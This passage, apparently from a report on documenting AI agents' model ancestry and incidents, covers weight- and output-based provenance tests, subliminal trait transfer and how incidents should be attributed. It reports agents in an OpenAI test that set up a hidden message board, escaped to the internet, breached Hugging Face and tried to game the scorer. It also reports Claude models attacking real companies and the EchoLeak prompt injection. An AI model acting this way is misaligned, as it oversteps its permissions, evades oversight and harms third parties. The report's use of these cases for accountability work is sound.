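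Merges complicate the family tree because a merged model has several parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that merges are about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. A card with room for only one base model therefore could not list all the parents of quite a few models that agents might use.

### How much ancestry developers declare

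Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million of them by July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parent in the "base_model" field, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent.

This figure probably overstates the problem, because some models have no parent and many uploads are experiments that nobody else uses. The share of derived models that name their parent would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from a count of filled-in fields.

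Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the declared links among 1.86 million models and found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep. On average a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggested automatic generation. The licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and the changes tended towards more permissive terms, even where that might breach the parent's licence. Developers who drop legal conditions may well also drop warnings about dangerous capabilities.

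Small gaps add up over a long lineage. If each developer named the parent 80% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three links would be complete 51% of the time and a chain of ten only 11%.

Software can recover some of the missing links between models and their parents. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models, mostly fine-tunes, whose cards had lost the "base_model" field. A simple program that searched the remaining text for model names found the right parent in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first model named. However, the parents of these models were already known, and a developer who leaves the field blank may be less likely to mention the parent elsewhere.

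Models that people use have gaps too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 152,246 models, nearly all of which had at least one "like" from a user. They could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets that an ancestor had declared. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated component lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and the lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) concludes that people rarely trace a model's ancestry because the documentation is incomplete, not because they lack interest. All of these studies cover public models. If B's developer sells B privately, there may be no public page for it.

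### Comparing weights

An examiner who has the files for A and B can test whether B descends from A. Ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, whereas two models that developers trained separately have almost nothing in common when one compares them weight by weight. A standard measure is the cosine similarity. If x and y are lists of matching weights from the two models,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

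which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. The score against an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003.

Their tool, also called modelDNA, combines several measures:

1. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from the suspect model, instead of about 15 gigabytes for a full model of that size. The positions are fixed in advance, so that samples from different models line up.
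2. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. Besides the cosine similarity, it compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, some small sets of weights that change little in training, and summaries of the weight matrices that survive certain attempts at disguise.
3. It turns the results into a probability that the suspect descends from each base model.
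4. It reports a match at 90% or above, and treats 50% to 90% as suggestive but inconclusive.

The whole process takes about two minutes on an ordinary laptop. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their ancestry, with eight candidate parents for each. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the candidates included it, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons.

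This is a good result from a small test. By the calculation used earlier for forged invoices, 107 comparisons without an error are compatible with a false-match rate of up to 2.8%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a blind search, because comparing one innocent model with 37 unrelated bases would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time, if the errors were independent. An examiner confirming a declared parent makes only one comparison, so the risk stays at 1%. A declaration is therefore worth having even if nobody trusts it, because it reduces the number of comparisons and, with it, the risk of a false match.

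The same method can sometimes work out what went into a merge. Suppose that M is 60% L and 40% B. Each weight in M is then 0.6 times the matching weight in L plus 0.4 times the one in B. It is hard to recover the proportions directly, because L and B both come from A and are nearly identical. The solution is to subtract A from everything:

M − A ≈ 0.6 (L − A) + 0.4 (B − A)

If the two fine-tunes had different purposes, L − A and B − A have little in common, so only one set of proportions fits well. For one public merge, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the developer's published proportions. But the examiner needs to have L and B among the candidates.

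Weight comparison has other limits. Similarity is symmetric, so a high score doesn't show which model came first, and two close relatives of the true parent may score equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that a determined developer can disguise a model, and they don't claim to catch every attempt. Their method also can't detect training on another model's outputs, because no weights pass between them, so it would find A but not D.

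Tests for whole lineages are at an earlier stage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses five trees that the researchers made themselves, each with seven or nine models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses real models from Hugging Face. In one version of its test, two true ancestors are hidden among ten candidates. A shortage of well-documented model families limits this work. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), the researchers had to substitute pairs of siblings for pairs of grandparents and grandchildren.

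A dispute from July 2025 shows why good tests may not settle whether one model was derived from another. An anonymous group published a comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. One statistical pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. The bank would want to know in advance who does the comparison and what score counts as a match.

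### Comparing outputs

An examiner who can't get the weights can still test where a model came from by prompting it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, 2025) describes such a test. The examiner sends the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, counts how often both continue in the same way, and checks whether they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do.

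On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of those that were derived, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. All of the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. A larger share of positive results would be wrong if derived models were rarer than they were among these models.

The bank couldn't run this test on the payment requests it receives, because C's scaffold adds its own prompts and turns the model's text into actions, which would hide much of the resemblance. C would have to give an examiner direct access to B for a few hours. This is a much smaller concession than handing over B's weights, which C's licence may not allow.

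### Traits that pass through training data

D's place in the graph matters more if B could have learned things from D that aren't visible in D's outputs, and experiments from 2025 suggest that this can happen between models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and co-authors gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards, although the data contained nothing about owls or any other animal.

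A harmful tendency could pass the same way. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned, and students trained only on its numbers then gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Filtering out numbers with sinister associations didn't prevent this.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Consistent with this, Cloud and his co-authors proved that if the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers only one step, whereas real training takes many, and the experiments used traits that are easy to measure. It is unclear how strong the effect would be in a commercial fine-tune that mixes data from several sources.

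C's card should therefore give D's base model or mark it "unknown". If D's developer trained it from scratch, C mainly has to worry about the content of D's outputs. If D is a fine-tune of A, then D and B have a common base, and a hidden trait of D could have passed to B through ordinary invoices, where inspection wouldn't reveal it. An unknown base is thus a reason to test B's conduct more thoroughly.

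### Do related models make the same mistakes?

The case for recording dependencies assumes that agents with a common ancestor are likely to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, partly supports this. It compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models had the same developer or architecture.

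But the study also found that the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Perhaps they learned from much the same web pages, or from one another's outputs. So if the cards of two agents list no common ancestor, the bank still shouldn't assume that their failures are independent. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared developers and architectures rather than declared ancestors, and looked at exam answers rather than payments. A list of ancestors is still the best way to find the agents that might have a specific flaw, but it is a poor way to estimate how many agents will fail at the same time.

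### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. It presented the model as its own and did not mention a base model. On the company's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at a tenth of the price for input text.

A developer then spotted a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model. Cursor confirmed the connection within two days of the launch. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the announcement and promised to do better with the next model. Cursor had permission to use Kimi under a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs models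 for others. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't want to admit that it couldn't build a leading model by itself.

Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. If s is the base's share of the total, the training that Cursor added, relative to the base, is

(1 − s) / s = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

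Cursor would thus have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot did, which is about nine times the EU's one-third threshold for treating a modifier as a provider.

The calculation assumes that Robinson's figure is right, includes all the training behind Kimi K2.5, and counts both companies' compute the same way, leaving out Cursor's failed experiments. Nobody outside Cursor appears to have checked the figure. But the conclusion doesn't require it to be very accurate, because the base's share would have to be 75% or more for Cursor to stay within the criterion.

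The Decoder's version of the statement refers instead to a quarter of the *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. On that reading, Cursor added three times Moonshot's pretraining, plus any later stages of training. Cursor would then fall below the criterion only if Moonshot's later training of Kimi K2.5 was at least eight times as large as its pretraining, which seems very unlikely.

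The invented model B added 0.5% to A's training compute. Relative to its parent's compute, Composer 2 added about 600 times as much. A card could accurately call both models "a fine-tune", but A's test results are a much better guide to B than Kimi's are to Composer 2. This is why a card should list the amount of added training next to the parent's name.

The link between Composer 2 and Kimi came to light only because of a stray identifier. Outsiders couldn't have compared the two models' weights, because Composer 2's aren't public. Even if they were, Composer 2's extensive further training would have made the comparison harder, although some of the patterns that modelDNA uses can survive such training.

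The House committees began their inquiry into Chinese models a few weeks later and wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb on 29 April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the committees found that Anysphere had built its flagship model on Moonshot's base, that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and that DoorDash had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX had bought Anysphere in August.

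Each company could have put these facts on a card in a few minutes, but it took a congressional inquiry to collect them. The inquiry also shows that even a truthful card might have been incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Jones names Moonshot among the companies the committees were looking into. If Moonshot did this for Kimi K2.5, then Composer 2 also depends indirectly on an American model. Cursor could have named Kimi K2.5 on launch day, but it had no way to record that earlier dependency.

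### Checking C's entries

A sceptic might object that a dependency field is just a claim by the party with the most to hide. That was largely true of Composer 2, where outsiders had no access to the weights. It is less true of a model whose files an examiner can open. C's card has four claims about ancestry, and the available checks differ a good deal:

| Claim on C's card | Available check | What remains uncertain |
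|---|---|---|
| Ledger Assistant 3.2 runs on B 1.4 | An auditor compares the hash of the file on C's servers with the published one | Whether C will still be using that file next week |
| B is a fine-tune of A 2.0 | Anyone with B's weights compares them with A's; with direct access to B, a comparison of outputs gives weaker evidence | Whether the parent was A 2.0 or a close relative |
| B's training data included D's outputs | An auditor reads the data records of B's developer | D's version, if the developer didn't keep it |
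| B has no other ancestors | An auditor compares B with a large set of known models | Parents outside the set, and any model whose outputs were in the data |

A hash is the most exact of these checks but also the narrowest. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't show that B descends from A. They also can't show which file C's servers load when a payment request goes out. If C called B over an API, the bank would have nothing to compare.

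Weight comparison fills part of that gap because it works when the files differ. If a card lists model A as the parent of model B and the comparison gives a similarity near zero, something is wrong with the card. A vendor that knows an auditor might run this two-minute test has good reason not to invent a respectable parent. The test also makes it riskier to leave out an embarrassing parent, provided that model is in the auditor's reference set.

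The last claim in the table is the hardest to establish, because each test looks for a particular ancestor and no test can rule out all of them. Records made during training would help more than tests run afterwards. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed list of components, including hashes of the datasets, while a developer is training a model. If B's developer had used it, C's developer could prove which invoice files went into B, but not who or what had written them.

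C should therefore attach a status to each link, such as "declared by B's developer" or "confirmed by weight comparison", with the date and the name of whoever did the check. It should write "no other ancestors declared" rather than call the list complete, so that the bank knows a warning about some other model might still apply to C's agent.

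## Which past incidents belong on the card?

Once C knows which models its agent descends from, it has to decide which of their past failures to list on the card alongside the agent's own. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They use the OECD's term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. It would be an incident if C's agent paid a forged invoice for a real customer, but a hazard if the customer spotted the forgery just before the payment went out. C's own trial, in which the agent paid 50 of 1,000 forged invoices, belongs with the other test results.

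After a real loss, the number of cards that need a warning depends on what went wrong:

| What an investigator finds | What the incident counts against | Cards that should change |
|---|---|---|
| The customer told the agent to trust every invoice from one address | The instance | That instance's card |
| C's scaffold answered the agent's question with a stock reply, and the agent took it as approval | The product | Every card for Ledger Assistant 3.2 |
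| B 1.4 obeys hidden instructions that B 1.3 ignored | The model version | Every product that runs on B 1.4 |
| A and all its fine-tunes obey such instructions | The model family | Every product that descends from A |
| C heard about the flaw in spring and did nothing | The developer | Every product that C sells |

Ezell and colleagues describe two faults that show the difference between a problem with a model and a problem with one product that uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered its users excessively. OpenAI suspected changes to the training, so any product that ran on the updated model could have had the same fault. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Somebody had modified its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. A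 company that ran the same model with its own instructions would presumably not have had the problem.

### A broad record or a narrow one

The case for a broad record is that nobody knows an incident's cause at first, and a shared fault can do a lot of damage while people look for it. If the bank hears only about incidents that count against Ledger Assistant, it will miss a failure at another vendor whose agent also runs on B. A broad record also makes it harder for C to leave past incidents behind by releasing a new version. If incidents attach to one version of a product, C can release version 3.3 with a clean card, even if it hasn't fixed anything.

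But with so few model families in use, counting every incident against a whole family would put the same entries on a large share of all cards, and the bank would soon stop reading them. Vendors would also take the blame for other people's mistakes, such as a test network that somebody else forgot to disconnect from the internet. And customers of a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds would have worse-looking cards than customers of a competitor that never searches.

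Much of this disagreement goes away if the card keeps warnings separate from blame. A warning can be broad and provisional, but the card should assign blame only once the cause is known, and only to whoever was responsible for it. For example, C's card could state that another company's agent, also running on B 1.4, had paid forged invoices for reasons still unknown, without implying that C did anything wrong. If an investigator later traces the fault to the other company's scaffold, C can mark the warning as closed.

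An incident can also have causes at several levels. Aviation investigators look at the organisation, the supervision, the conditions and the unsafe act, and Ezell and colleagues apply a similar scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffold didn't filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving, and the model may have treated the attacker's commands as the user's. The scaffold's failure belongs on Copilot's card. The model's failure belongs on the model's card, but the entry would have to be provisional because public information doesn't show exactly how and why the model complied.

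### What a report needs for attribution

Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, a link to any public documentation, and technical settings that would help someone reproduce the event. Investigators need the version to reconstruct what happened, and can use it to group incidents caused by the same system. The report should also describe the agent's tools, including their versions and what they let the agent do, and attach activity logs with the sensitive parts removed.

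Developers should keep more records than they report, in case an investigator asks for them, including complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and a change log for each new version. For C, the change log may be the most useful. If wrong payments began the day after C moved from B 1.3 to B 1.4, the new model is an obvious possible cause, though C should check whether it also changed the scaffold that day.

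Existing public databases mostly lack this information. According to Ezell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both draw on news articles. As of 2025, their data did not include activity logs, system details or information about tools. The databases are good for seeing which industries or kinds of harm come up most often, but they rarely show which version was at fault. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes three break-ins to "Claude AI models", but its summary, which the site labels as AI-generated, gives no version. The bank couldn't tell from it whether an agent running on a particular Claude model was affected.

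METR asks for similar facts and some that are harder to establish. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. It also wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner. An agent card could likewise record the model version and conditions first and add the cause later.

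### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. They also got onto the internet through flaws in that service and looked for solutions elsewhere. They found exposed Hugging Face passwords and access keys, and from 11 to 13 July they got into parts of the company's production systems.

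OpenAI found several causes. Training had reinforced similar cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted one another's goals. The tests also ran without many of the safeguards that customers get. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' conduct. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI adds that its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to bypass, so the attack gained them nothing.

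Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For the next few days, nobody outside OpenAI could have updated the right card. The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials and an account that appeared in both investigations. An agent ID would have helped little, because the agents were using other people's credentials.

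According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out the main attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. One of them repeated an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a third model used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. This model belonged to the same family as the forthcoming Astra but had different later training.

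These facts suggest the following changes:

| Card | When it should have changed | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The internal research model, for OpenAI's staff only | Late May | Hazard: agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its involvement | Incident under reduced safeguards, cause under investigation |
| Products that run on GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 July | Possible warning, with the product's own safeguards listed |
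| GPT-5.6 Sol, again | 26 August, when OpenAI published its report | Smaller part in the attack; another model led it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, at release | Incident involving a related model with different later training |

The safeguards make a large difference to the incident in the third row. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and system prompt. A product's card that repeated the incident without its conditions could therefore exaggerate the risk. But a vendor that writes its own scaffold can't claim the same reduction until it has tested its agent.

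OpenAI's response supports passing warnings on to derived models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. The link to Astra is weaker, because belonging to the same family doesn't show that one model inherited the other's weights or behaviour. A note on Astra's card seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't present the July attack as Astra's own.

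The first row concerns an internal record that the public would never see, but it might have done the most good. OpenAI staff noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and were advised that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the leaders of the response didn't realise how significant the message board was, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI failed to act on. If the May observation had been on an internal card for the model, whoever approved the restart would have been more likely to see it.

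### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own logs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations and its evaluation partner, the security firm Irregular, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July.

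The immediate cause was simpler than in OpenAI's case. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" gave the models access to the open internet. They were playing "capture the flag", a game of breaking into a machine to find hidden text. PBS reports that the scenario was fictional and that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The models attacked real organisations, two of which had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

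According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Anthropic says they had their ordinary safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that customers' models have.

These incidents belong on the models' cards because they show that the models kept going when they reached real systems. An agent that mistakes a real network for a simulated one could make the same mistake when working for a customer, although a customer is less likely to have told it to attack anything. A strict supporter of narrow records might leave the incidents off, since the models had instructions to break into something and somebody else had left the connection open. That would be fair if the card were only about blame. Even so,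 Anthropic described its approach to the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

The cards for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 should therefore have been updated by 30 July with an entry giving two causes, a misconfigured test environment and a model that mistook real systems for simulated ones. Cards for products that run on either version could have copied the second cause the same day as a possible warning. The first cause belongs in the records of whoever runs the tests. Other Claude versions didn't need an entry unless somebody found the same behaviour in them.

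### How stale a card can be

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. The card for the exact model version behind the agent should have had a provisional entry as soon as the developer knew of the access, and products that ran on that version should have had a possible warning soon afterwards. If the developer knew on the first day, the cards were out of date for 12 weeks because nobody passed on the information. They were also out of date if it found out only in September, because nobody had checked for such access earlier.

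This makes a difference to the remedy, and the other two cases suggest that discovery can take much longer than disclosure:

| Case | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the first break-in, 11 to 20 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | At least 85 days, from some time in April to 24 July | 6 days |
| Medicare portal | Part of the 84 days | The rest of the 84 days |

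The total is what matters to the bank. If C's agent makes 200 payments a day, it will make 16,800 in 84 days. During that time, the bank's software could check the card every morning, find a valid signature and no new incidents, and leave the payment limit unchanged.

Logs can also be deleted before a late report arrives. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If a report arrived on day 84, the logs of an event that nobody had flagged would have been deleted 54 days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed with some approved customers to store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. C's agent does both, so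 C should probably keep its logs for at least several months.

C can't eliminate the delay, but it can show it by including the date of the last search and what it searched in any entry such as "no known incidents". "No wrong payments found in a review of all logs up to 31 August" is much stronger evidence than a blank field, and the bank can see when it is becoming outdated.

### Counts without the amount of use

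A list of incidents naturally invites readers to count them. Suppose, as an invented example, that Ledger Assistant has 12 wrong payments on its card and a rival agent has two. The rival looks six times better. But Ledger Assistant has made 6 million payments and the rival only 100,000. The rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use:

- Ledger Assistant: 12 / 6,000,000 = 2 wrong payments per million
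- The rival: 2 / 100,000 = 20 wrong payments per million

So the rival's rate is ten times higher, but that figure is based on only two incidents. If wrong payments happen independently, the 95% range is about 2.4 to 72 per million for the rival and about 1 to 3.5 for Ledger Assistant, so the ranges overlap slightly. If the two agents were equally reliable, the rival would have about a 2% chance of making two or more of the 14 wrong payments. The bank has good reason to think the rival is worse, but it can't be sure the rival is ten times worse.

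A new agent with no incidents in 1,000 payments would have the cleanest card of the three, but its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3,000 per million payments, by the calculation used earlier for test runs.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs across the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. This rate is far more informative than the number of incidents alone, but it comes from tests with reduced safeguards, so it shouldn't appear on a product's card as a failure rate for ordinary customers.

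It can also be unclear how to count an incident. The attack on Hugging Face was one intrusion, but about 1,200 agents used the message board, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Counting agents would make the attack look like a thousand separate failures, while counting it as a single incident would give it the same weight as one forged invoice. Each entry therefore needs to state both the unit of counting and the size of the harm.

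Usage figures are easier to get for some systems than for others. C knows how many payments its agent has made, and a company that serves a model on its own computers can count the requests. Nobody counts how often people run an open-weight model such as A on their own machines, so there is no way to calculate a rate for incidents involving A. A's card can list them as warnings but shouldn't suggest that they are common or rare.

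### Eight agents with known incidents

The second AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents: Claude Code, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Perplexity's Comet and ServiceNow's AI agents. The index's incident field covers events from 2025 and includes vulnerabilities that may never have harmed anyone. For two of the five browser agents, the concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Claude Code's entry describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers misused the product, so simply counting entries would lump different kinds of problems together.

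The other 22 agents may have had fewer problems, or fewer people may have looked for them. The list includes Claude Code, which has the fullest safety entries in the Index, but not Moonshot AI's agent, which has almost none. That isn't a good reason to conclude that Moonshot's agent has the better record. Only 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or other programme for reporting vulnerabilities, so outsiders who found a flaw in one of the other 12 may not have known whom to tell.

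Anthropic's breaches are an even clearer reason not to trust a lack of reported incidents. For about three months, its models' records on this point looked clean because neither the company nor two of the three victims had noticed anything. For most of these 22 agents, the accurate entry is therefore probably "None found" rather than "None".

### Duties to report

The law requires some developers to report serious incidents to governments. The EU AI Act applies this duty to providers of models with systemic risk, who must report without undue delay. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have their own:

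| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
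| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

These periods start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that one has happened. A developer that discovers an April breach on 24 July can therefore report it in August and still be on time. The deadlines would limit the second delay in the Medicare case but not the first. The periods will rarely start for a company that seldom checks its logs, because it will discover few incidents.

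The state laws also leave out most of what the bank cares about. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only that last category might fit the attack on Hugging Face, and that is debatable. The attack looks more like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, although it is less clear how the duty applies to a research model that OpenAI never released.

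The contents of the reports differ too. Under the EU's code, a report should identify the model involved, describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether the event arose from the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could meet SB 53's requirements without giving a version number, which Ezell and colleagues consider essential.

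None of these rules requires the developer to send its report to the companies that build on the model. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information from the reports, once a year from 2027. If B's developer had to report an incident, C might learn of it from the news or from a notice that the developer sent voluntarily or under a contract. The bank would depend on C to pass the information on. The bank could make this a condition of access, with a deadline of perhaps two days after C hears of an incident involving its agent or any model on the card.
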